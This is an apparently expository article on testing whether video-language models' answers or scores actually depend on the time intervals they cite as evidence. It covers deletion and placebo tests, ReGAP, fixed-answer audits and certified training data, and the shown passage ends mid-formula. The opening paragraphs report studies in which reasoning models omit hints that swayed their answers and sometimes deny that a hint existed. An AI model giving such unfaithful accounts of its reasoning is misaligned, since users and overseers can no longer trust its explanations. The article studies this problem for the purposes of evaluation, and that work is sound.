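Research on text models had already found that the reasoning a model writes before an answer may leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that text suggesting a particular answer could change a model's choice without the model mentioning it in its written reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic reported similar omissions by models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which such models denied that a question contained a hint, although their answers followed it.

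Reading a model's reasoning as well as its answer can reveal influences that the answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither.

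*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. By the same logic, an interval could be a real but incomplete reason for a score. If a model marks one fall but also took points off for slow skating, the fall still affected the score. A post-rationalised interval is worse, because the answer would have been the same without it.

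### Evidence that a model encodes and then overrides

Sometimes a network registers what happens in a video but gives an answer that contradicts it. In one REVEAL test, Sethuraman and colleagues played videos backwards. A model given a reversed video of a candle, in which the wax rises and the candle re-forms, described a candle melting.

Sethuraman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors, to distinguish forward from reversed videos and so find where the information about direction was lost. Guessing would be right half the time. The probe was right 73.1 per cent of the time on vectors from the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the frames, and 66 to 68 per cent of the time in early layers of the language model, but only 51.4 and 53.0 per cent in two late layers. They conclude that expectations about how events normally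 unfold override the visual evidence. The drop fits that explanation, but the late layers could also store the direction in a form that a linear probe can't read.

A leading question can have a similar effect. Sethuraman and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-word probabilities for a real video and a blank one. The divergence was 4.27 for a neutral question but only 0.48 for one that recited the steps of an omelette recipe before asking for the last action. With random noise in place of the blank video, the figures were 1.98 and 0.10. The video hardly affected what the model wrote once the text contained an answer.

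Models also accepted some false claims from users. People rejected 89.6 per cent of these claims, compared with 78.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a coach asks why a clean landing was poor, a model might therefore give a low score and mark the landing as the reason. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Some details never reach the language model in a usable form. A probe that classified four kinds of camera movement from the vision encoder's vectors was right only 39.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. The models identified camera movements in 10 to 20 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for people.

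Sethuraman and colleagues didn't ask the models for intervals, but both kinds of failure could lead a model to name the right interval without using it. A model can find a jump from a rough impression of the movement, but judging the jump may depend on the angle of a blade or a brief loss of balance. A model could also mark the right seconds because it recognises a jump, then score the landing according to how such jumps usually go. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in models that process images, which sometimes attended to the right region but described it incorrectly.

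### When the interval is wrong

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a score or an answer because its interval is wrong. Shu and colleagues inserted short clips into unrelated videos and wrote multiple-choice questions answerable only from those clips. Video-Thinker answered 54.1 per cent of them correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, but only 17.5 per cent of its claimed intervals overlapped the inserted clip by at least 0.3.

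Even if Video-Thinker answered correctly every time it gave a good interval, it must have answered at least 44 per cent of the remaining questions correctly. That is well above chance, so it must often have used the inserted clip while giving a different interval.

If a model marks a clean spin as the reason for a low skating score, a coach who replays the spin and finds nothing wrong has good grounds to reject the explanation. The score may still be right, because the model may have lowered it for a fall that it didn't mark.

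## How is a claimed interval tested?

A coach can replay a claimed segment to see whether it contains a fault. To find out whether the fault affected the score, someone has to change the video and run the model again. The simplest way is a deletion test, which removes or masks the segment and measures how much the score changes.

DeYoung and colleagues apply this idea to text classifiers with two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence the model loses without the highlighted words, and it should be high if the prediction depended on them. Sufficiency is how much confidence the model loses when it has only those words, and it should be close to zero. Comprehensiveness can be negative, which means that the model became more confident without the highlighted words.

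Some explanations rank all the words instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the drops. They did the same with words ranked at random. These are the average drops for two tasks, judging film reviews and checking claims against a source:

| How the words were ranked | Film reviews | Checking claims |
|---|---|---|
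| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 |
| At random | 0.058 | 0.034 |

In the claim-checking task, removing the words with the most attention lowers the model's confidence by 0.037. Removing random words lowers it by 0.034, so the first drop is little evidence that the high-attention words matter more than others.

### The damage done by any edit

Removing part of an input takes away information, but it also produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, their network's accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information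 needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and most of the original fall seems to have come from the altered images being unlike the training data.

Hooker and colleagues showed the same problem with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 numbers carried any information. When they removed the 12 useless numbers first, without retraining the model, its accuracy still dropped quickly, so a deletion test would have rated the worst possible explanation as fairly good.

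ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the supposedly important parts from every training and test image, then trains a new network. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletions, the deleted parts were informative. Many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking on this test. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry explanations.

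Retraining also can't explain why the original model gave a skater's routine a 7.0, because it produces a new model, trained on routines with ten seconds missing. The alternative is to keep the original model and add a placebo edit, which is the same edit applied to an equal amount of video elsewhere. If cutting seconds 20 to 30 changes the score mainly because of the abrupt join, cutting seconds 40 to 50 should change it about as much. Only the difference between the two effects is evidence about the segment.

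### The reliance gap

Shu and colleagues use a measure called ReGAP, short for "reliance gap", to test reliance, meaning how far a model's answer depends on the content of the interval it claims. The model first watches the full video, claims an interval and chooses one of several answers. Shu and colleagues record the probability p of that answer, then delete the claimed segment and run the model again. As a placebo, they do the same with three random blocks of the same length from the rest of the video, deleting one at a time. After each deletion, they record the probability of the original answer, even if the model now prefers another one.

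Probabilities are awkward to compare near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 looks tiny, but it doubles the chance that the model picks something else. Shu and colleagues therefore convert each probability to a logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, and 0.99 has a logit of 4.60. For each question, the contrast is

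c = logit(average p after the random deletions) − logit(p after deleting the claimed segment)

Some models are much more confident than others, and the same loss of evidence can move their logits further. To allow for this, Shu and colleagues divide by the model's typical confidence on full videos:

ReGAP = average of c / average of |logit(p for the full video)|

Here are three invented questions. Each has a full-video probability of 0.90, which we assume is also the model's typical confidence, so the divisor is 2.20. ReGAP averages over many questions, so the last row shows only what each question would contribute.

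| | Segment matters | Segment hardly matters | Evidence is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability after random deletions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Probability after deleting the claimed segment | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Contrast c | 1.99 | 0.09 | −1.10 |
| Contribution to ReGAP | 0.91 | 0.04 | −0.50 |

A ReGAP of 0 means that deleting the claimed segment lowers the answer's probability no more than deleting other video does. At a ReGAP of 1, deleting the segment typically lowers that probability to about 0.5.

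Negative values occur when the model got its answer from video outside the claimed interval. The random blocks come only from outside that interval, so deleting them sometimes removes what the model used, while deleting the claimed segment never does. In the last column of the table, two random deletions might leave the probability at 0.90 while a third removes the evidence and lowers it to 0.45, for an average of 0.75.

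The deletion includes an extra second on each side of the claimed interval, in case its edges are slightly off. The remaining frames keep their original timestamps. After each deletion, the model writes its whole output again, so it may claim a different interval before answering. ReGAP therefore shows whether the answer depends on the video in the claimed segment, but not whether writing down the interval influenced the answer.

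The test takes fairly little compute, at five runs per question. Redrawing the random blocks changed the ReGAP of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by at most 0.021. The test also needs no human labels, so people can use it on unannotated videos.

### Hiding the only evidence

To test ReGAP, Shu and colleagues needed videos in which they knew which segment the answer came from. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide this, because models can often answer without the annotated segment. They therefore built ReliaNeedle by inserting clips into unrelated videos. On this set, Video-Thinker often answered correctly but marked the wrong seconds.

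In one example, a clip of a person with a sandwich occupies seconds 12.3 to 23.7 of a 100-second video about something else. The question is what the person did with the sandwich, and the options are that they took it, ate it, put it down or threw it. All four are plausible, though not equally likely, so it is hard to guess the answer from the wording alone.

Two people checked 1,000 candidate questions, and either could reject any of them. They removed 197 that were badly posed, 32 that someone could answer without the clip and 46 whose clip resembled the surrounding video, which left 725. When Shu and colleagues deleted the inserted clips, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

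The researchers then replaced the model's claimed intervals with their own and calculated ReGAP for each. ReGAP was above 1 when the interval matched the inserted clip. It fell as they moved the interval away from the clip and became negative once the interval covered only the unrelated video. Changing the interval's length also lowered ReGAP. An interval that is too short leaves some of the evidence in place, and one that is too long makes the random deletions longer too, so they do more damage. A model therefore can't get a high ReGAP by claiming most of the video.

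This is strong evidence that ReGAP can find the segment an answer depends on when there is only one. Shu and colleagues also compared ReGAP with two checks that delete nothing. In the first, a larger model tried to answer each question from the claimed segment alone. Ranking nine systems by how much better the larger model did with claimed segments than with random ones gave almost the same order as ReGAP, with a correlation of 0.917. In the second, people rated how well claimed intervals matched the part of the video that showed what the answer described. Across six models, these ratings had a correlation of 0.943 with ReGAP.

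These correlations make it unlikely that ReGAP's rankings are just a side effect of cutting up videos. But the larger model and the human raters had no information about what the original model had used, so they could judge only whether the interval was a good place to look.

### Keeping the answer fixed

In temporal grounding, the interval is the answer, which makes a deletion test harder to interpret. Suppose a model returns 13 to 24 seconds for the query "a person fixing a doorknob", then returns 30 to 38 seconds after we black out those frames. The first answer may have depended on the deleted frames, or neither answer may have depended on what the video shows.

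Jin and colleagues avoid this with a fixed-answer audit. They supply the annotated interval as the answer, rather than letting the model write a new one, and record the probability the model assigns to each token. This measures evidence dependence, which is how much the model's confidence in a fixed answer depends on the frames in the annotated interval.

Let ℓ(x) be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens for the original video x. Let x_E be the video with the annotated frames blacked out, and x_O the video with as many other frames blacked out. Then

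evidence drop: d_E = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_E)

placebo drop: d_O = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_O)

difference: ψ = d_E − d_O

The placebo drop is an average over three random choices of frames. To find the effect of training, Jin and colleagues compare the trained model with the model it started from, called the base. They use only the questions on which both give a correct interval:

Γ = average of (ψ for the trained model − ψ for the base)

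These invented numbers show why the placebo matters:

| | Evidence drop | Placebo drop | ψ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Model that learned to use the event | 1.65 | 0.05 | 1.60 | +1.40 |
| Model that learned to react to any edit | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

An evidence drop of 1.65 means that, on average, each token of the answer became about five times less likely. The two trained models would look the same if judged by that drop alone.

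Training involves randomness, so Γ is rarely exactly zero even when nothing of interest has changed. To measure how large Γ can get by chance, Jin and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds and audited one copy against the other, for each of two versions of their training method. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for Γ reached as far as 0.23 from zero when they blacked frames out, and 0.31 when they replaced them with frames from another video. They treat anything smaller as noise. This threshold is rather uncertain because it comes from only two pairs of models, so a Γ of 0.25 would be weak evidence of a change, while 1.5 would be strong evidence.

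The placebo frames are scattered through the video, while the annotated frames form one continuous block. One long black gap might disrupt a model more than many short ones. Jin and colleagues repeated the audit with continuous placebo blocks, and the models that had a large Γ still had a large Γ, so the difference in layout doesn't seem to explain their results.

Another test is whether the score depends on different segments when the question changes. In a video with two annotated events, such as fixing a doorknob and opening a window, the question is about the window, but the answer stays fixed at the doorknob interval. If the model matches the question to the video, masking the window event should now affect the score more than masking the doorknob event. If the model has only learned to expect damaged video at the seconds named in the answer, changing the question should make no difference.

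ReGAP and the audit can disagree about the same model because they edit different parts of the video:

| | ReGAP | Fixed-answer audit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval edited | The model's claimed interval | The annotated interval |
| Answer measured | The model's own answer | The annotated answer |
| Human labels needed | No | Yes |
| Main result | One model's reliance | Change in evidence dependence after training |

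Suppose a skater falls at second 25, and a model lowers its score because of the fall but highlights a clean spin at second 45 as the explanation. Editing the annotated interval, which contains the fall, would show that the model depends on the fall, while editing the claimed interval would show that the spin had little effect on the score. The second result matters more to a viewer, who is shown the spin as the reason for the score.

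The audit also leaves out any reasoning the model would normally write before giving its interval. This prevents the reasoning from affecting the comparison, but a model that relies heavily on such reasoning may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Changing the stated interval

Deleting video can't show whether the interval a model writes affects the answer that follows. Shu and colleagues tested this by replacing wrong intervals from Video-Thinker and Video-o3 with correct ones. Because any interruption might cause the model to reconsider, their control was a random interval of the same length, tried on the same questions. If the answer depends on the interval, accuracy should rise with the correct one and stay about the same with the random one.

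A model can pass a test that changes its stated interval but fail one that deletes that segment from the video, or the reverse. If a skating model writes its score before its interval, changing the interval can't affect the score. But the score may still depend heavily on the fall that the interval marks, which would make the interval a faithful explanation. Another model might write the interval first, read "final ten seconds" in its own output, and lower the score because skaters are often tired by then. Its score would change with the stated interval even if it made no use of the video in those seconds.

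Replacement works better for correcting an interval than for proving that the original one mattered. If the answer stays the same after the replacement, the model may not have used the interval, or it may have received the right segment and still answered wrongly.

### Sham replays and scrambled frames

Some systems search a long video with software tools, retrieve a few frames, describe them in writing and answer from those descriptions. Running such a system twice on the same frames can produce different descriptions and therefore different answers. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that allows for this variation.

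They take the frames that the system retrieved for its original answer and process them again in two ways. A "sham" replay uses the frames unchanged. A "destroy" replay scrambles each frame so that it keeps its overall mixture of coarse and fine patterns but loses recognisable shapes. The score for a question is

Δ = share of destroy replays that change the answer − share of sham replays that change it

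On 1,258 questions about long videos, with three replays of each kind, the answer changed in 63.9 per cent of destroy replays, which scramble frames, and 34.6 per cent of sham replays, which leave them intact. The difference of 29.3 percentage points barely varied between three repetitions of the whole experiment. Without the sham replays, we might have attributed all of the changes in the destroy replays to scrambling.

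The score for a single question is much less reliable. With three replays of each kind, Δ can take only seven values. If the chances of a changed answer are δ_d for destroy and δ_s for sham, and the replays are independent, the variance of Δ after k replays of each kind is

[δ_d(1 − δ_d) + δ_s(1 − δ_s)] / k

For a question with the average rates, the standard deviation is about 0.39 with three replays and 0.21 with ten. With three replays, it is larger than the average effect of 0.29, so a display that labelled individual highlights "used" or "not used" on this basis would often be wrong.

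A sham replay measures how often the answer changes when the video is undamaged, so unlike a placebo edit, it can't show the effect of scrambling unimportant frames. Some of the 29.3 points may therefore come from the odd appearance of scrambled frames rather than the loss of the evidence in them.

AlHamidi and colleagues used Δ to choose answers to correct, but it did not clearly do better than choosing at random. If scrambling the evidence makes no difference, the system may have ignored it, and a second attempt might do better. They sent the 538 questions with a Δ of zero or less to another model, which answered from the same evidence. This corrected 98 wrong answers and made 57 right answers wrong, a net gain of 7.6 for every 100 questions sent. Choosing the same number of questions at random gave a net gain of 5.1 to 5.3, and chance could explain the difference between the two methods.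 When they increased the replays from three to ten, Δ became more precise, but the gain from using it to choose questions shrank.

Scrambling frames can change a model's answer even when replaying them would not correct it. For example, a model might mistake a skater's deliberate low slide for a fall. Scrambling those frames would change its score, but replaying them would probably lead to the same mistake. In AlHamidi and colleagues' data, when the retrieved frames overlapped the annotated interval and the answer was still wrong, scrambling changed the answer 19 points more often than a sham replay did. This sensitivity shows that the answer depended on what was in the frames. For a replay to correct the answer, the frames must also contain the right answer and a model must be able to recognise it.

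### Evidence that appears twice

Deletion tests are much better at showing that a segment mattered than at showing that it didn't. In the earlier example of a fall and its slow-motion replay, deleting the fall alone left the score unchanged. The model could have used the fall, the replay or both, and ReGAP would be near zero in each case.

Even within a single event, neighbouring clips carry overlapping information, so hiding one may leave its content available in the next, as Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Places an Action Boundary?*. They study networks that find actions in long videos, and test explanations on continuous blocks of clips as well as on single clips. They also restore hidden clips in many random orders, which is the idea behind the Shapley values that Price and Damen calculated for frames.

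When people know where the duplicates are, they can delete them together. If removing only the fall or only the replay changes nothing, but removing both raises the score by two points, then either one alone is enough to lower the score by that amount. The control should then delete two other segments of the same lengths. Finding all the duplicates is harder in a surgical video, where a surgeon may fumble the needle in a dozen stitches and the claimed interval may cover only one.

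Testing the segment on its own can help too. If the model rates needle handling low for the claimed stitch alone and high for other stitches alone, the fumble in that stitch is enough to lower the rating, even though deleting it from the full video has no effect. That would support a highlight that offers the stitch as an example of the fault, but not a claim that the overall rating depended on it.

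ReliaNeedle avoids duplicates by design, so a low ReGAP is less ambiguous there than on ordinary video. On a real skating routine, a low ReGAP remains ambiguous until someone has checked for replays and repeated faults.

### Cutting out a fall

A further problem is that deleting a segment from a scored performance can change the correct score. Even a perfect judge would score a skating routine differently if a fall were cut from the video. By contrast, if we cut the seconds in which someone picks up a cup, the right answer to the question of what they picked up stays the same.

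Deleting a segment may also change the score in an unexpected direction. Viktoria Helgesson's opening triple toe loop earned 2.80 points after losing 1.30 for poor execution. A model that follows the rules exactly could mark this jump as a reason for her low score. Deleting the jump removes the 2.80 points along with the fault, so her technical score falls. Someone who expected it to rise would conclude that the explanation was wrong, although the model had correctly deducted the 1.30 points.

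Replacing the jump with another triple toe loop that she landed properly would be a better test. With a neutral grade of execution, the jump would earn its base value of 4.10, and the score should rise by the 1.30 points she lost for the fault. This test matches the claim more closely, because highlighting a fault implies that the score would have been higher if the skater had done the same jump well.

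Replacement also needs a control, because the new clip may have different lighting, a different costume or an awkward join, any of which could affect the score. We could replace one of her other jumps with a version of the same jump that she performed about equally well. The score should hardly change, and any change is an estimate of the splice's effect.

Good replacement clips are hard to find for competitions but easier to find for training sessions, where the same person repeats the same movement in front of the same camera. Diving may also be suitable, since dives of the same type follow the same sequence and the FineDiving dataset marks where each step begins. In their audit, Jin and colleagues took replacement frames from unrelated videos to remove the event, whereas here we want to keep the event and remove only the fault.

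### Testing a numerical score

ReGAP and the fixed-answer audit both measure probabilities, and most models for action quality assessment return a number of points instead. The test that follows is an adaptation of ReGAP's controlled deletion to such scores, not an established measure. Let f(x) be the score for the full video, S the claimed segment and r₁ to r_K other segments of the same length. Then

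controlled effect = f(x without S) − average of f(x without rₖ)

We can try this on the earlier models A and B, which both scored a routine 7.0 and blamed a stumble between seconds 20 and 30. Suppose that all the changes in their scores were increases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the full routine | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Score without the claimed segment | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Average score without another ten seconds | 7.1 | 7.1 |
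| Controlled effect | +1.3 | 0.0 |

The sign of the change in score matters. If a model's score fell by 1.4 points without the stumble, the segment would affect the score, but not in the way the explanation implied. Lan and colleagues similarly keep the direction of change when testing networks that output the start and end of an action, because the size of a shift in the start time doesn't show whether the evidence makes it earlier or later. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) also adapts deletion to numerical predictions. It replaces the inputs one by one and measures the area between the resulting curve of predictions and a straight line, both for the inputs that supposedly raise the prediction most and for those that supposedly lower it most.

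To compare models that use different scales, we could divide each model's controlled effect by the standard deviation of its scores across many videos. ReGAP's divisor wouldn't work because a score of 7.0 has no logit.

The test needs many routines before a good result means much. A 60-second video cut into equal ten-second segments has only five others to compare with the claimed one, so a segment chosen at random would have the largest effect of the six in about one video out of six. The control segments should also resemble the claimed one. Removing a jump will usually affect a skating score more than removing ten seconds of gliding, whether or not the model detected a fault in the jump, so the fairest control for a segment with a jump is another segment with a jump.

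A test should also measure the output that the interval is supposed to explain. Lan and colleagues found that edits which changed a network's confidence in the type of action didn't reliably move the start and end times it predicted. Similarly, a skating model might need the marked seconds to recognise a triple toe loop but grade its execution from something else. Testing its confidence in the label would then give little evidence about how it awards points.

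Some studies have come close to this kind of test. In 2014, Pirsiavash, Vondrick and Torralba plotted the effect of removing each part of a skating routine in turn, which allowed comparisons between segments. But they used the deletions to find the important moments, and had no separately claimed interval to check.

*Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning* (Yanik, Kruger and colleagues, 2022) checks a separate explanation. Its model tracks the surgical instruments in videos of trainees cutting a circle from gauze, then predicts a numerical score and whether the trainee passes. The explanation is a heatmap along the path of the instruments, showing which movements mattered most for the pass or fail verdict. For one trainee who failed, it highlighted repeated unsuccessful attempts to cut the first half of the circle.

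To validate the heatmaps, Yanik and colleagues used them to mask the tool movements, expecting the model to do better with the important parts emphasised. The share of correct pass or fail verdicts rose from 95.1 to 99.7 per cent. This suggests that the heatmaps contain useful information about skill, but the test differs from a controlled deletion. It measures accuracy over many trainees rather than the change in one trainee's score. It also compares masked movements only with unmasked ones, so it doesn't show how a random mask would have affected accuracy. Finally, a heatmap made for a particular verdict may reveal that verdict through its shape, which could raise accuracy even if the heatmap highlighted the wrong movements.

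The same model predicts a score, so a controlled test would be straightforward. Someone could remove the highlighted attempts at cutting from one copy of the trial video, remove equally long stretches of other cutting from a second copy, and compare the two predicted scores. Better still, they could replace the failed attempts with a clean cut by the same trainee and measure how much the predicted score rises.

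## What have the tests found, and can training make the answer depend on the interval?

Training a model to name the seconds behind its answer does not usually make the answer depend more on those seconds. Shu and colleagues compared ten open video-language models that answer questions and mark intervals as evidence with their general-purpose base models. Nine come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one from Qwen3-VL-4B. On ReliaNeedle, where only an inserted clip contains the answer, nine of the ten had a lower ReGAP than their base model.

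The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B and four of the models trained from it. An interval counts as right if it overlaps the inserted clip by at least 0.3.

| Model | Correct answers | Right intervals | ReGAP, all | ReGAP, right intervals | ReGAP, wrong intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.598 | 0.945 | 0.302 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3% | 64.7% | 0.611 | 0.700 | 0.448 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8% | 62.3% | 0.468 | 0.763 | −0.019 |
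| VideoChat-R1 | 52.6% | 46.8% | 0.375 | 0.709 | 0.081 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1% | 17.5% | −0.011 | 0.384 | −0.095 |

VisionCoach answers more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and finds the clip more often, but it relies less on the intervals it gives. Video-o3, which replays its chosen segment before answering, is the only one of the ten models with a higher ReGAP than its base, and chance could easily explain the difference of 0.013. Even Video-o3 relies less on its correct intervals than Qwen2.5-VL-7B does. Its overall ReGAP is about the same because it finds the clip more often and relies more on its wrong intervals.

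Some of the "wrong" intervals contain evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's intervals last about 5 seconds on average, and the inserted clips about 15. A four-second interval entirely inside a 15-second clip has an overlap of 0.27, so it counts as wrong. This probably explains part of the 0.302 in the last column.

The comparison also depends on how ReGAP adjusts for confidence. Most of the trained models are far more confident than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and without the adjustment they would mostly show a larger effect of deletion than Qwen2.5-VL-7B does. As a check, Shu and colleagues counted how often a deletion changed the answer, which doesn't depend on the scale of a model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, deleting the claimed segment changed the answer 24.4 percentage points more often than deleting a random one. The difference was 0.4 points for Video-Thinker and 30.1 for Video-o3. Five of the ten models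 were clearly below their base on this measure, Video-o3 was clearly above, and the other four did not clearly differ. So the evidence that training lowered reliance is strong for about half of the models. For most of the rest, it shows only that training brought no clear improvement.

On ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed little reliance to begin with. Its ReGAP was only 0.09 on Video-Oasis, a collection of questions from 14 benchmarks that leaves out those a model can answer without visual and temporal information. VideoChat-R1.5 had a ReGAP of 0.08. LOVE-R1, another model that replays segments, reached 0.36, although it had scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ReliaNeedle.

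### More correct intervals, but no more dependence

In temporal grounding, Jin and colleagues found that training could make a model give many more correct intervals without making its answers depend more on the evidence. They used the fixed-answer audit to compare several trained models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The dependence column gives Γ, the change in how much more the annotated answer's score falls when they mask the event than when they mask other frames. They treat values within 0.23 of zero as noise.

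| Training | Change in accuracy, points | Change in dependence (Γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +9.4 | −0.09 |
| Reward for overlap | +13.6 | 0.00 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 |

A Γ of zero means that training didn't change the base model's dependence on the event, which was small but positive, so a model can have a Γ of zero and still use the event. Jin and colleagues also masked frames and had the model trained with an overlap reward write new intervals for the questions it had newly learned to answer. When they masked the event, 24 per cent of its intervals were still correct, compared with 88 per cent when they masked other frames. The model clearly used the event, but its new answers didn't depend on it more than the base model's correct answers had.

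The models improved partly because they got better at finding events. When Jin and colleagues moved an event to another part of the video, the intervals from Time-R1, TimeZero and VideoChat-R1 moved with it 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the base model's did. A model can get better at using the event's frames when they are present without its confidence dropping more when they are missing.

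Both studies tested VideoChat-R1, with apparently different results. Its reliance on claimed intervals was well below the base model's, while its evidence dependence had hardly changed. These results are compatible because in temporal grounding the interval is the answer, so there is no separate answer that could be independent of it. In question answering, the model outputs both an interval and an answer, and training can improve the interval while the answer still depends on something else. A model that gives a skating score and marks a fall also produces two separate outputs, so ReGAP's finding is the more worrying one for scored video.

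### Training only on evidence that matters

Shu and colleagues trace much of the low reliance on the interval to the training data. They repeated their deletion check on four datasets used to train such models. Without the annotated segments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 82 to 91 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 94 to 98 per cent after random deletions. From examples that can be answered without the annotated segment, a model can learn to output both the annotated interval and the right answer without connecting them.

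Their remedy, evidence certification, keeps an example only if its annotated segment is both sufficient and necessary for the answer. Two large video-language models from different families act as judges. Each must answer correctly from the full video and from the segment alone, but incorrectly when the segment is removed. Suppose the question is what a cook added to a pan. If the ingredient is still visible a minute later, the judges can answer without the annotated segment, so the example fails.

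When Shu and colleagues applied this test to a mixture of 20,000 existing examples, only about 2,000 passed. That was enough to raise reliance but not to improve the intervals, so they built a pipeline called RelyGen to produce more:

1. A language model removes questions that it can answer from the text alone.
2. It rewrites each remaining question and answer as a description of an event.
3. Other models caption the video in 30-second clips and select the clips that match the description.
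4. Two further models independently locate the event in those clips. RelyGen keeps the interval they share if their overlap exceeds 0.7.
5. The two judges certify the example or reject it.

The resulting dataset, EviCe, has 20,000 examples. Deleting the annotated segments from it leaves Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only 13.6 per cent of its correct answers. The table shows how supervised fine-tuning on different data changed that model's results on ReliaNeedle:

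| Training examples | Correct answers | Right intervals | ReGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.60 |
| 20,000 existing | 58.2% | 61.3% | 0.44 |
| 2,000 of these, chosen at random | 57.0% | 46.6% | 0.48 |
| 2,000 of these, certified | 57.2% | 46.8% | 0.75 |
| 20,000 from RelyGen, not certified | 57.9% | 60.0% | 0.42 |
| 20,000 from RelyGen, certified (EviCe) | 59.4% | 68.1% | 1.07 |

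Both uncertified sets of 20,000 examples improved the intervals but lowered reliance. Certified examples raised reliance at both sizes, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. EviCe also raised ReGAP in two models that already claimed intervals, from 0.44 to 0.99 in VideoChat-R1.5 and from 0.49 to 1.20 in LOVE-R1. Both models also answered slightly more questions correctly. The uncertified RelyGen examples lowered their reliance and accuracy.

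Measuring this success with ReGAP is somewhat circular, because certification selects examples in which deleting the segment changes the answer, and ReGAP measures the effect of deleting a segment. But the improvement also appeared on Video-Oasis, which Shu and colleagues did not build this way. There, training on EviCe raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ReGAP from 0.09 to 0.41 and its accuracy from 29.8 to 34.2 per cent.

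Certification would be harder to use for performances with repeated faults. If a surgeon fumbles a dozen stitches and the labels mark only one, the judges can still see the other eleven, so the example fails. It could pass if the labels marked all twelve. EviCe allows multiple evidence intervals per example, and about 31 per cent of its examples have more than one.

### Rewarding the answer or the interval

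Good examples can still produce low reliance if the reward is wrong. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a third of EviCe, then used the rest for reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

| Reward | Correct, ReliaNeedle | ReGAP, ReliaNeedle | Correct, Video-Oasis | ReGAP, Video-Oasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 1.07 | 33.0% | 0.35 |
| Correct answer | 61.2% | 0.86 | 34.8% | 0.28 |
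| Correct answer and overlap | 61.5% | 0.96 | 34.9% | 0.31 |
| Overlap only | 60.8% | 1.15 | 34.7% | 0.44 |

Rewarding only the interval improved the answers almost as much as rewarding the answers did. That makes sense if the model already answers from its interval, because a better interval then leads to a better answer. Rewarding correct answers also rewards outputs that have the right answer but the wrong interval. Shu and colleagues think this is how the model learns that it doesn't need the interval.

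Fine-tuning on certified examples had to come first. Without it, rewarding only overlap left ReGAP on ReliaNeedle at 0.54, slightly below the untrained model's 0.60. Rewarding only answers brought it down to 0.17. Both of these trained models still answered about 64 per cent of ReliaNeedle questions correctly, more than any model in the table. On Video-Oasis they did worse than the models in the table that had reinforcement learning.

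Other base models don't follow the pattern exactly. With Qwen3-VL-8B, skipping the fine-tuning and rewarding answers gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks than the recommended recipe and raised ReGAP on ReliaNeedle slightly, from 0.61 to 0.69. With GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a model from another developer, the same training raised ReGAP from 0.66 to 0.85. So rewarding answers doesn't always lower reliance. In all three models, though, fine-tuning on certified examples produced much higher reliance, and a reward for answers alone then reduced it. The overlap reward preserved it better, although GLM-4.1V's ReGAP still fell from 1.33 to 1.09 on ReliaNeedle.

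### Putting the deletion test into training

None of these rewards includes a check of what happens when the evidence is missing. Jin and colleagues added one to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. As in their audit, the answer is always the annotated interval, x is the original video, x_E is the video with the event's frames edited, and x_O is the video with the same number of other frames edited.

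Let r(x) be the log-probability that the model in training assigns to the annotated answer, minus the log-probability that the base model assigns to it. The loss for one edit has three terms:

evidence margin: softplus(−β[r(x) − r(x_E)])

placebo contrast: softplus(−β[r(x_O) − r(x_E)])

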